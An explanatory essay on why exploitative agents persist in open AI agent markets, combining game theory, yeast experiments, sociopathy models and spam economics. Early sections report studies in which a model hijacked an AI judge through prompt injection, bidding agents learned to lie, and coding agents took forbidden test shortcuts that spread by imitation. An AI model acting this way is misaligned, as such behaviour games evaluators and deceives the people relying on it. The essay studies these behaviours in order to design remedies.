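# Stable minorities of exploitative agents in open AI agent markets

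## Open agent markets and stable mixtures of honest and exploitative agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan a task, acts through software tools, checks the result and continues until it finishes. People and companies already use agents to shop, write code and answer customers, and some now deal with agents that strangers run. An open agent market is a market or registry that AI agents can enter with little or no vetting of who runs them. One example is ClawHub, where anybody can publish an add-on for the open-source agent OpenClaw. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification study of autonomous agents, counted more than 40,000 add-ons there. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines another example, a job marketplace where software can post paid tasks for people to do.

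"Open" here refers to who can enter a market, so an open market may still have an operator who writes rules and deletes listings. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an open environment more strictly, as one with no central authority and nobody to vouch for the agents in it. They advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) similarly distinguishes closed teams of agents with a shared task from open systems where the agents' goals may conflict.

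Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect that on the current path a large agent economy will emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human one. Fraud among agents would then cost people money. The question is whether some share of cheating agents is unavoidable in open agent markets, and how far reputation, identity checks, deposits and removal can reduce that share.

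### Where exploitative agents come from

An exploitative agent is a participant that gains by taking value from others against their interest or the market's rules. This definition covers only conduct, but which remedies work depends a good deal on how the agent came to behave that way.

The most obvious exploitative agent is one that somebody built to cheat. *Agent Bazaar* (2026), which tests language models in simulated marketplaces, includes a scenario where one dishonest owner cheaply runs many seller accounts, each with its own reputation. The *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* data include real cases. People posted jobs involving credential fraud through the site's programming interface, which let them repeat their own schemes at scale.

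Other exploiters start out as honest agents that an attacker hijacks. Agents read web pages, messages and files, and in an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text there that the agent obeys as if its owner had written it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describe agents that act for people as a new target for attack. They also ran a small experiment on AI systems that judge other AI systems. They trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned prompt injection, then asked it for film reviews that would score as high as possible. When its instructions named another language model as the judge, it tried to hijack the judge in 4% of cases, and it got a score of 1,000 from a judge told to stay between 0 and 10. When the instructions named a human judge, it never tried.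 Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, an economic analysis of agents in markets, expect the incentive to attack agents' decision rules to grow as agents handle more trade. Field evidence is still thin, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* reports no hijacked agent in its data and lists the threat as theoretical.

Some agents learn to cheat because it wins them contracts. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents bid against each other for contracts, and the client saw only what the bidders said about themselves. After a session, each agent reflected on how it had gone and rewrote its own instructions. In the version that permitted deception, the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max, rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more falsehoods. But even when the instructions said nothing about deception, every model told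 at least one falsehood in 84% or more of its single-round sessions, so the experiment mostly shows agents getting better at something they already did.

Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with one faulty test, which only a forbidden shortcut could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% took the shortcut, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's shortcut marked "accepted". The effect depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same accepted shortcut, reported the faulty test all 84 times.

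These origins call for different remedies. A deposit that the market confiscates for misconduct penalizes the operator of an agent built to cheat. If the agent was hijacked, however, its owner, who is also a victim, loses the deposit, and the attacker loses nothing. An identity check may keep out a known fraudster, but it does not detect that a verified company's agent has recently learned to cheat.

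### Evolutionary stability and replicator dynamics

The theory of how honest and dishonest types can coexist comes from the study of animal fights. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals with dangerous weapons so often hold back, as when rival male snakes wrestle without using their fangs. They explained this with the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, which is roughly a way of behaving that no mutant can beat once most of the population has adopted it.

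The exact test for stability compares a common strategy, I, with a newcomer, J. Strategy I is stable if it earns more against I than J does. If the two tie, strategy I must earn more against J than J earns against itself. The tie rule covers newcomers that do as well as everyone else while rare, and so can multiply by chance until they start meeting each other.

Sometimes no single behaviour is stable. Maynard Smith and Price found that in a contest where the animal that waits longest wins, the only stable outcome is a mixture. Either different individuals behave differently, or every individual varies its behaviour from one contest to the next. The difference matters to a market operator, because banning every agent that has ever cheated makes sense if 10% of agents cheat all the time, but would remove every agent if all of them cheat 10% of the time.

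Evolutionary stability is a yes-or-no test. It leaves out how a population gets to the stable point, and for that theorists use replicator dynamics, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces to work by Taylor and Jonker and by Zeeman in the late 1970s. The rule is short: a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. If x is the share of exploiters, then

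rate of change of x = x × (exploiters' average earnings − everyone's average earnings).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "evolution" in these models can mean cultural change, where people drop one habit and take up another, so the models don't require genes. In an agent market, a strategy spreads when operators copy a profitable agent, when users switch to it, or when an agent rewrites its own instructions to adopt the strategy. Hammond and colleagues count such selection pressures among seven risk factors that can lead groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict or collusion. They also recommend borrowing the concept of frequency dependence from biology, which means that a strategy's payoff depends on how common it is. They leave open which parts of the theory carry over to AI and which need adapting.

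Selection does seem to carry over. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put 20 language-model agents in a market for arithmetic answers. They replaced each agent that went bankrupt with a reworded copy of one of the five most profitable. When the market charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote but did not fine mistakes, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in 25 rounds. When it fined mistakes instead, accuracy rose to 94%. No agent knew the payment rule or received any feedback, so none can have been scheming. Under the token charge, the agents with low charges survived, and they happened to be the inaccurate ones. But the agents never dealt with each other, so an agent's earnings did not depend on how common its strategy was. The experiment therefore did not test frequency dependence, which stable mixtures require.

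### A market that settles at 10%

Suppose agents meet in random pairs and each is either honest or an exploiter. The numbers below are invented, and the letters are standard for games of this kind.

| | Partner is honest | Partner is an exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| An honest agent earns | R = 3 | S = 1 |
| An exploiter earns | T = 4 | P = −8 |

Two honest agents both do well when they deal with each other. An exploiter does slightly better than that against an honest agent, who gets a payoff of 1. Two exploiters seriously harm each other.

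If x is the share of exploiters, an honest agent meets another honest agent with probability 1 − x and an exploiter with probability x. It earns an average of 3(1 − x) + x = 3 − 2x, while an exploiter earns an average of 4(1 − x) − 8x = 4 − 12x. When exploiters are very rare, they earn nearly 4 and honest agents earn nearly 3, so exploitation spreads. As it spreads, exploiters meet each other more often, and each loses 8 when they do. The two averages are equal at x = 0.1, where both types earn 2.8 and neither type's share grows.

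If the operator finds and removes half the exploiters, their share of the market falls to about 5%. Honest agents then earn 2.9, while the remaining exploiters earn 3.4 because they meet fewer of their own kind. Since exploiters earn more, their share climbs back to 10%. At 20%, exploiters would earn 1.6 and honest agents 2.6, so the exploiters' share would fall. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) gives the general result that, in games of this type, any starting mixture of the two ends up at the same proportions.

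The 10% mixture also passes the 1973 test, so no newcomer can spread. Every strategy earns 2.8 against the mixture, so the tie-break applies, and the mixture must earn more against a newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. The mixture earns 0.1 against a pure exploiter, while a pure exploiter earns −8 against itself. Against a purely honest agent the mixture earns 3.1, while honest agents earn 3 against each other.

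The purge failed because it left the payoffs unchanged. How quickly a purge fails depends on the intensity of selection, which is Hammond and colleagues' term for how quickly agents copy successful peers, or how quickly users and developers replace one agent with another. Software can be copied quickly, so an operator should not expect the effects of a purge to last long.

By contrast, if a lasting penalty, such as fines and lost accounts, reduces exploiters' earnings by an average of 0.5 per encounter, they earn 3.5 − 12x, and the balance moves to 5% and stays there. A reduction of 1 or more drives them out entirely.

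### Stable does not mean small

The general formula for the exploiters' share is

x = (T − R) / ((T − R) + (S − P)).

When two honest agents meet, each earns R, and when two exploiters meet, each earns P. When an honest agent meets an exploiter, the honest agent earns S and the exploiter earns T. T − R is the gain from cheating an honest partner, and S − P is the gain from being honest with an exploiter. In the example these are 1 and 9, so the exploiters' share is 1/(1 + 9), or one tenth. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, derive the same result in terms of the honest share and show that the mixture is stable only if both differences are positive.

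Exploiters are a small minority in this example mainly because two exploiters who meet each get −8. If they merely wasted each other's time and got 0, S − P would drop from 9 to 1, and the formula would put exploiters at 50% of the market. That mixture would be just as stable, and everybody would earn 2.

If victims lose 1 instead of keeping 1, S is −1, which is less than P at 0, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. Honest agents earn 3 − 4x and exploiters earn 4 − 4x. Exploiters earn 1 more at every value of x, so their share rises until no honest agents remain, and no mixture of the two is stable. Everyone then earns 0, whereas each agent would earn 3 if all were honest.

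In a real market, scammers rarely do each other the kind of harm that the −8 represents. Fraud is more likely to be limited because victims become scarce or wary as it spreads. Checking a partner takes time or money, so buyers skip it when fraud is rare and do more of it when fraud is common. Like the −8, this makes exploitation less profitable as it grows, which is enough to produce a stable mixture.

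The model has other weaknesses. It assumes that agents meet at random, but *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), a model of AI-assisted attack and defence, finds that the long-run outcome depends on who is connected to whom. It also assumes that agents are either honest or not. Sasaki and Okada studied cheating that comes in degrees, with agents adjusting their behaviour gradually. Full contributors and outright cheats often merged into one population that contributed an intermediate amount. In a market, that would mean all sellers exaggerate a little, so there would be no distinct minority of cheats to remove.

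Imitation is the more worrying problem. A mixture is stable only if exploitation becomes less attractive as it spreads. Vaid also ran networks of 256 coding agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so cheating became more attractive as it spread. These agents were solving programming problems and lost nothing when a neighbour cheated, so the figures don't show how common exploitation would be in a market. But they suggest that in a market where agents copy each other freely, exploitation might keep spreading instead of levelling off.

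### Exploiters who lose money and persist anyway

Everything so far assumes that exploitation pays at least as well as honesty at the resting point, but exploiters can persist even when it pays less. Suppose 20 bad listings arrive in a registry every day and each survives for five days before moderators delete it. The registry then holds 20 × 5 = 100 bad listings at any moment. This follows from Little's law in queueing theory, which says that the standing number equals arrivals per day times the average days each one survives. Profit does not appear in this formula. If each listing costs 10 to put up and one in 20 brings in 150, a day's batch costs 200 and earns 150. Exploiters lose money on average, but the registry still holds 100 bad listings as long as new exploiters keep arriving at the same rate.

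Maynard Smith and Price described a similar mixture in animal contests. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles, and expected the population to consist mainly of animals that fight by the rules and hit back when attacked. Mutation would keep a few animals with the losing styles in the population. Animals that occasionally attack unprovoked gain from it only if some opponents never fight back, and in the simulation they became the main type once such opponents made up more than 7% of the population. The young, old and sick would always supply some of these easy victims. A steady stream of inexperienced users could do the same in an agent market.

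Hijacked agents fit the arrivals model better than the payoff model. Their owners never chose exploitation and may lose money from it, so poor returns to the agent don't reduce the number of hijacked agents. That number depends on how many agents attackers capture each day and how soon someone notices.

The two mechanisms can look alike from the outside. If half of the 100 bad listings are deleted, and each day a fifth of the remainder disappears while 20 new ones arrive, the count is back to about 84 within five days, so a rebound after a purge doesn't prove that the mixture is stable. Blocking new arrivals is a better test, because the bad listings then die out under entry-removal balance but persist in a stable mixture, where agents already inside switch to exploitation whenever it pays better. The remedies also differ. Under entry-removal balance, deleting listings in one day instead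 of five cuts the standing number from 100 to 20, even if exploitation pays as well as before. That holds only if arrivals stay at 20 a day, which is unlikely in a market where a banned seller can cheaply open a new account.

### Unavoidable at what level, at what cost and for whom

Some exploitative agents are almost certainly unavoidable in an open market, because somebody will try to cheat in any market that admits strangers and no moderator can remove cheaters instantly. Knowing this is of little use without knowing how common they are. A registry is still worth using if one listing in a thousand is malicious, but not if half are.

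In the worked example, removing every exploiter would raise an honest agent's earnings from 2.8 to 3 per encounter. If the necessary checks and deposits cost each honest agent more than 0.2 per encounter, honest agents are better off tolerating the 10% of agents that are exploiters. In the market that settles at 50% exploiters, removing them is worth 1 per encounter to each honest agent, so much more expensive controls would be worthwhile.

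But those are averages, and the people who pay for enforcement are often not the people it protects. A market operator that charges a fee on every trade also earns it on fraudulent ones, so it may see little reason to spend money on moderation. A deposit that a large company would barely notice can keep out a small honest developer. Fraud probably hurts newcomers most, because they know the least about whom to trust. Assessing a particular market therefore requires estimating how many exploiters remain once everyone has adjusted to the controls, what it would cost to reduce that number, and whether the operator, honest participants or victims would pay.

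## Cheating yeast and antisocial people as stable mixtures

Biologists have produced stable mixtures of cooperators and cheats in the laboratory, using baker's yeast. This yeast prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose. When it has only sucrose (table sugar), it secretes an enzyme, invertase, that breaks sucrose down into those two. The reaction happens just outside the cell membrane, and about 99% of the resulting sugar drifts away to other cells. Making the enzyme takes energy, so a mutant without the necessary gene saves that energy and lives on sugar that others release. Biologists call the enzyme-makers cooperators and the mutants cheats, without implying that the cells have intentions.

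*Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* (Allen and Nowak, 2013) describes how Gore and colleagues (2009) grew cooperating and cheating yeast together. Cheats multiplied when a few were added to a population of cooperators, because sugar was plentiful and they didn't use energy to make it. Under a wide range of conditions, cooperators also multiplied when a few were added to a population of cheats. Cooperators kept about 1% of the sugar they made, which was enough to put them ahead when there was hardly any other sugar. Each type did better when it was rare, so most mixtures settled at a point where both survived. The payoffs follow the same pattern as in the invented market that settles at 10% exploiters.

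The 1% is essential because, as Allen and Nowak explain, cooperators and cheaters may coexist if a cooperator keeps some of the benefit of its own work. If everything goes to others, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation disappears unless something else supports it. Gore and colleagues also changed the outcome by altering the cost of cooperating or the amount of glucose in the medium. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* found that cooperation spread when microbes kept more of the shared resource for themselves.

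### Coexistence or collapse

Gore and colleagues started each day's growth at the same population density, so their experiment could not show how cheats affect population size. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, let the size vary. They grew yeast in small wells for 23.5 hours, diluted each culture 667-fold with fresh medium, and repeated the cycle. A population that multiplied less than 667-fold in a day therefore shrank. Cooperators and cheats carried fluorescent proteins of different colours, so the researchers could count each type daily. They followed 60 cultures with different starting densities and shares of cooperators for five days, or about 50 generations.

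Cultures that started with too few cells or too few cooperators to build up a supply of simple sugar died out, even though the cooperators' share was rising. The rest spiralled towards a stable mixture of cooperators and cheats. While sugar was plentiful, cheats outgrew cooperators, until there were too few cooperators to feed everyone and the population shrank. In a thin population, the little sugar that cooperators keep for themselves gives them the advantage, so their share recovered, followed by the sugar supply and the population. Sanchez and Gore started another 60 cultures close to this equilibrium and saw the same spiral over eight days.

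At the resting point, only 8.6% of the cells were cooperators and the rest were cheats. Yet the population was nearly as large as one without cheats, at about 57,800 cells per microlitre compared with 59,600. Sanchez and Gore describe the loss as less than 10%, and the gap between those two averages is within measurement error. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that a yeast population can even do best as a group when it contains both cheats and cooperators.

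### Normal output, lost resilience

The damage appeared when Sanchez and Gore diluted the cultures 32,000-fold for one day instead of 667-fold. All six populations of pure cooperators recovered, but all six mixed populations went extinct. After repeating the test at ten different strengths, they estimated that the largest dilution the mixed populations could survive was about five times smaller than for pure cooperators.

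The low density of cooperators makes the result less surprising. In Sanchez and Gore's model, growth stays slow until the density of cooperators passes a threshold. A mixed population has almost as many cells as a pure one, but only about 5,000 of its 57,800 cells per microlitre are cooperators. After the severe dilution, it has roughly one cooperator per six microlitres, while a pure population still has nearly two per microlitre. The mixed population's cooperators are then too sparse to restart its sugar supply.

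The speed of change mattered as well as its size. In another test, the researchers permanently raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold. When they did this in one step, all six pure populations survived but only one of the six mixed populations did. When they first paused for ten days at 1,333-fold, all twelve survived. Their explanation is that the pause lets a mixed population settle at a new resting point, from which it can survive the next step.

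The market model in the previous section cannot show this weakness because it tracks only the shares of honest agents and exploiters, not the size of the market. In real markets, a fairly small group of honest sellers may sustain the trust that everyone else relies on to trade. Total sales could then look normal until a scandal or the departure of a few large sellers caused a collapse that a more honest market would have survived. Operators would probably get better warning from the number of honest sellers and the time trade takes to recover from small disruptions than from total sales.

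The yeast is limited evidence, because the mixture that forms reliably in the laboratory may be rare or absent in nature. Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats, and all of them made the enzyme. One possible reason for the difference is that laboratory machines shake the cultures continuously, which spreads the sugar evenly and gives cheats easy access to it.

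Cell density also affects the outcome. Zorrilla González and Travisano (2026), in *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis*, studied a different yeast, whose cooperators form clumps that sink quickly. Each day the researchers kept only the cells at the bottom of the tube. Cheats do not clump, so they grow faster, but they can sink by sticking to the cooperators' clumps. In more dilute cultures, cheats met clumps less often and their share fell faster. Their projected long-run share also depended on density, although that projection extrapolates a curve fitted to only 15 days of data. A figure such as 8.6% therefore applies only to a particular strain under particular conditions.

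### Antisocial people and the game of Chicken

Some psychologists have used the same theory to explain why a small share of people habitually exploit others. Mealey (1995), in *The sociobiology of sociopathy*, proposed two kinds of sociopath. Primary sociopaths, in her account, lack emotions such as guilt and empathy, largely for genetic reasons. She argued that selection keeps them at a small, fixed share of every society, because deception benefits the deceiver only while it is uncommon. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and turn to cheating in response to their early circumstances, such as poverty or inconsistent discipline, so their number varies. In the figures Mealey collected, the two kinds together made up 3–4% of men, less than 1% of women and about 20% of US prisoners.

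Mealey illustrated her argument with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiters take over completely. Colman objected in his commentary on her paper, titled *Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), that a two-person game of this kind could not support her conclusion. He suggested a version of Chicken in which many people play each other in random pairs, because it leads to a fixed share of exploitative behaviour.

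In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. *Chicken*, Stanford University's explanation of the game, gives 3 points to a driver who goes straight while the other swerves, 2 to each if both swerve, 1 to a driver who swerves alone and 0 to each if they crash. Drivers who never swerve are the exploiters. With these payoffs, T − R and S − P are both 1, so by the general formula half the population would be exploiters.

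In *Antisocial personality disorder*, Colman and Wilson (1997) tried to explain a much lower share of exploiters. The disorder, a diagnosis for people who persistently violate the rights of others, has a low and fairly stable prevalence in very different societies, even as those societies spend more on fighting antisocial behaviour. Times Higher Education, reporting on their work, put the prevalence at 2% of the population, compared with a reported 50% of prisoners. In the Stanford version of the game, changing the value of a crash from 0 to −48 would produce a 2% share of exploiters, because cooperating with an exploiter instead of crashing would then gain a player 49 times as much as exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating.

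Colman and Wilson found that antisocial people must be rare when exploiting a cooperator brings only a tiny gain compared with "the relative loss to the cooperator". In the general formula's notation, the gain is T − R. The condition matches the formula only if the loss means S − P, which is how much worse off a cooperator facing an exploiter would be if it turned exploitative too. The loss would more naturally mean R − S, which is what the victim loses by being exploited, but that quantity does not appear in the formula.

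In this model, exploitation can stay common even when it severely harms victims. If T = 4, R = 3, S = −5 and P = −6, the exploiter gains 1 and the victim loses 8, but exploiters still make up half the population.

Colman and Wilson also predicted that if antisocial behaviour spreads socially, for example by imitation, others will replace antisocial people who are removed. The antisocial share of the population would then recover, as the share of exploitative agents did in the invented market after a purge. Times Higher Education reported that they considered the "prison works" policy futile for this reason.

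That conclusion goes too far, because prison is a lasting threat and keeps removing offenders, whereas a purge happens only once. If people weigh the risk of prison before they offend, that risk shifts the equilibrium, as any lasting penalty does. Even if nobody weighs it, steadily removing exploiters lowers their share of the population for as long as the removals continue. Because others take their place, locking up a hundred offenders prevents less crime than those hundred would have committed, but it may still prevent some.

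### Does the model explain real prevalence?

The match with real prevalence is weak evidence for the model. Colman and Wilson obtained it with what they call "suitable payoffs", which can produce any share between 0 and 100%. Changing the payoff for a crash from −48 to −23 would give a share of 4%, and nobody has measured the true payoff in human life. To test the model properly, researchers would have to estimate the payoffs from other evidence and then predict the prevalence, or observe whether antisocial behaviour rebounds after removals as the model requires.

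The prevalence figure is also partly a matter of convention. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews evolutionary accounts of psychopathy, a related diagnosis, and puts its prevalence at around 1–3% of the population. Clinicians score people out of 40 on a checklist and usually require 30 for a diagnosis, but in some countries they require 25. The current view is that psychopathic traits lie on a continuum, with no natural gap between psychopaths and everyone else. If so, the model explains the size of a group defined by a cutoff that clinicians chose.

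Ene and colleagues find some support for treating psychopaths as a cheating minority. In experiments, people with psychopathic traits cooperate less and are good at appearing genuine while they deceive. But the standard examples of frequency-dependent types are animals with fixed, inherited strategies. In bluegill sunfish, for instance, large males raise young, while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. There is little evidence of such types in highly social species. Genetic factors account for an estimated 40–60% of the variation in psychopathy, and genes probably make people vulnerable to it rather than causing it directly. People also adapt their behavior to their situation.

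These objections count most against a genetic account such as Mealey's primary sociopathy, although her secondary type allows for the influence of childhood. Colman and Wilson's social version doesn't require a genetic cause, but it still assumes a fixed proportion of habitually antisocial people. It may be enough to suppose, more simply, that roughly the same share of each generation combines the genetic and childhood risks. Prevalence would then stay roughly constant whether or not antisocial behaviour benefits the people who engage in it. That would be a case of entry-removal balance, and it would give no reason to expect others to become antisocial in place of those sent to prison.

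### What carries over to software agents

Some assumptions that are doubtful for people are reasonable for software. A scammer can run a thousand copies of one program, and the program is as distinct a type as a strain of yeast until somebody edits it. When an operator bans a profitable scam agent, its owner or a competitor may be able to launch a replacement the same day. Colman and Wilson's prediction about removal is therefore more plausible for agent markets than for the people it was meant to describe.

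Agents are harder to sort into distinct types when they learn to cheat or cheat only in some situations. Maynard Smith and Price described mixtures that come from permanent differences or random variation, and Mealey also lists mixtures in which everyone cheats when circumstances favour it. Agents built on the same language model could easily behave this way. The number of "exploitative agents" among them would then depend on an arbitrary cut-off, much as a diagnosis of psychopathy does, and changing the circumstances would do more to reduce cheating than banning individual agents.

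The assumption of fixed payoffs fails most clearly. A yeast cheat cannot redesign itself to avoid other cheats, but the owner of many scam accounts can program them to recognize and avoid each other. In Chicken, the low share of exploiters depends entirely on how badly they hurt each other when they meet. If the owner prevents those meetings, exploiters can become far more common even if no single scam becomes more profitable.

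Honest agents can adapt too. Ordinary yeast makes less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so it cooperates mainly when cheats are using up the supply. A buyer's agent could similarly pay for extra checks only when fraud is increasing. But because both honest and exploitative agents can be redesigned, conditions in an agent market can change overnight when a new scam or defence spreads. Most of the mixed yeast populations failed to survive sudden change, so a market that already has many exploiters may cope well with slow decline but still be badly exposed to a new kind of attack.

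## Email spam and the economics of tiny success rates

Nobody has measured how much people gain from exploiting others in general, but researchers have come close to measuring it for email spam. Spam is unwanted bulk email. Some of it advertises goods such as unlicensed medicines, and some is phishing, where the sender poses as a trusted person or company to obtain passwords or money. Email is a very open system because anyone can write to anyone without permission.

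A spam campaign breaks even when

response rate × profit per sale = cost per message.

The response rate is the share of all messages sent that lead to a sale. The campaign makes money if the left side is larger. This condition leaves out the harm to recipients, just as the formula for the exploiters' share in Chicken leaves out the victim's loss.

Spam can work at much lower response rates than postal advertising because it costs far less to send. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) cite estimates that direct mail costs at least $250 per thousand letters. At that rate, if each sale brings a profit of $49 before mailing costs, about one recipient in 195 has to buy for the mailing to break even. An email campaign with the same profit per sale can cover its costs with one buyer among millions.

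### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Kanich and colleagues measured a real response rate by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's owners passed their orders through intermediary machines. The researchers ran eight of these and changed the links in some of the spam, which Storm would have sent anyway, so that people who clicked reached harmless copies of the advertised websites. The copy of the pharmacy website took no payments, so the researchers counted a sale when a visitor reached the purchase page.

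Over 26 days, Storm directed 347.6 million pharmacy emails through these machines. Mail servers accepted an estimated 82.7 million, which led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 sales worth $2,731.88. That is one sale per 12.4 million messages, at about $98 each. Spammers often sell on commission, and if they keep half, their profit per sale is about $49. The most the campaign could afford to spend on each message was therefore

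(28 / 347.6 million) × $49 = $0.0000039,

or about $4 per million messages. The going rate for hiring somebody to send spam was a little under $80 per million, which is twenty times too much.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so the spam was presumably profitable. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, because it targeted almost the same mix of addresses as the emails that spread Storm's own malware. In that case, the main cost was the labour of a few good programmers. The researchers observed only about 1.5% of the network, and they estimate that the whole network, running continuously, would have brought in $3.5 million a year in sales. They warn against applying their response rate to other campaigns. With only 28 sales, chance alone could have moved the count by ten either way.

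Margins were so thin that even a tiny charge could have stopped the campaign. A fee of a thousandth of a cent per email would be $10 per million, more than twice what the spammers could afford, while a person who sends 100 emails a day would pay 37 cents a year. But Storm sent its mail from hijacked computers, so the bill would have gone to their owners. Deposits have the same weakness when an attacker hijacks somebody else's agent.

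### What spam costs everyone else

American firms and consumers lose almost $20 billion a year to spam, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide, according to *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012). The ratio of losses to revenue is about 100 to 1, and it would be higher if losses outside the United States were included. The working-paper version (Reiley and Rao, 2012) puts the ratio at three times that of car theft.

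Most of these losses don't come from people who fall for spam. *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012) lists the components: time spent on junk, real messages lost in the junk folder, prevention services, and servers with over five times the capacity that email would otherwise need. Exploitation that almost always fails can therefore still be very expensive. Rao and Reiley add that the losses would be much higher if firms did not invest in anti-spam technology. The optimal amount of fraud depends on whether another dollar spent on filtering would save more than a dollar, but their ratio doesn't show this because it is an average.

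### Cutting off the payments

Filters can push a campaign below break-even by lowering the response rate. The other way is to reduce the profit per sale, and *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) identified payment processing as a good place to do it. The researchers bought goods from shops that advertised through spam and traced the payments. A few banks processed most of the sales, and a single bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60% of the researchers' purchases. Spammers can cheaply replace a lost web address, but few banks were willing to deal with these shops, so a shop that lost its bank had few others to turn to. A scarce service that many exploiters depend on is called a chokepoint.

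Card networks and the owners of counterfeited brands then tried to cut off the payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the banking relationships of counterfeit medicine and software sellers over two years that included some of these efforts. One person in the trade complained that Visa "is burning us with napalm" and that, for customers in some countries, certain sellers were lucky to get half their payments through. If half the sales fail, the break-even cost in the Storm example drops from $4 to $2 per million messages. A shop's failed payments lower the break-even cost for every spammer who works for it, however good they are at evading filters. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that payment intervention also limited services that knock websites offline for a fee.

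Sellers adapted to the pressure, so card networks have to maintain it. It also works only against exploiters who need a bank, so it doesn't stop phishers who steal passwords instead of selling something. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.9 million phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 and found that extortion emails commonly demand cryptocurrency. Closing a chokepoint may therefore displace some exploitation into other kinds of fraud, which can be worse for victims than overpriced pills.

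### Spam sent and spam seen

Spam made up 44.99% of the world's email in 2025, down 2.28 percentage points from the year before, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. Rao and Reiley quoted a figure of 88% in 2012, according to Pearson's *The economics of spam*. The two figures were probably calculated differently, so the apparent halving is only a rough guide to the change.

People see very little of this spam. Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. That is about 14 billion a day. If those are 99.9% of the total, around 14 million a day get through. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see one spam email about every six months. The true rate is surely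 higher, because Google can't count spam that neither its filters nor its users recognize.

Large providers already filtered spam well in 2008. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its pharmacy emails to test accounts, and Gmail let 0.007% of them into the inbox and Hotmail none. But many smaller mail domains appeared to have no effective protection. Spam can persist by reaching these addresses, much as aggressive animals in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation persisted by exploiting the few opponents that never fought back.

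Better filtering can even increase the amount of spam sent. If half as many messages get through, a spammer must send twice as many to make the same sales, and will do so if the campaign still covers its costs. Kanich and colleagues describe how filters drove spammers to vary each message, send from hijacked computers and send more. The amount of spam sent is therefore a poor measure of how well users are protected. The amount users see is a better measure, but it leaves out the cost of protecting them.

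Neither figure gives the share of email users who are spammers. One team with a botnet can send billions of messages, so a tiny minority of senders could produce 45% of all email. Similarly, 1% of the agents in an agent market might make half of all offers, so an operator would need to count exploitative agents and exploitative transactions separately.

### Making senders prove who they are

Email was designed without a reliable way to check who sent a message. Since February 2024, Gmail has required anyone who sends it 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate them, which means proving that they come from the domain (the part of the address after the @) they claim. These senders must also make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted mail. Gmail tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now permanently rejects some non-compliant messages, according to Google's *Email sender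 guidelines FAQ*.

The rules greatly reduced unauthenticated email, their direct target. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google figures showing that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages and that senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, so it has an interest in reporting good results.

Unauthenticated mail can fall without spam falling, since some of it came from honest companies with badly configured systems, and spammers can authenticate their own domains. The effect on spam is harder to see. Kaspersky's spam figure was slightly lower for 2025 than for 2024, but the highest month of 2025 was November, at 52.87%, just as Google tightened enforcement. Kaspersky measures email worldwide, not only at Gmail, so this doesn't show that the rules failed. Google's users did report 35%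 fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. Google credits security features it launched over the year, and their effect can't be separated from that of the sender rules in this figure.

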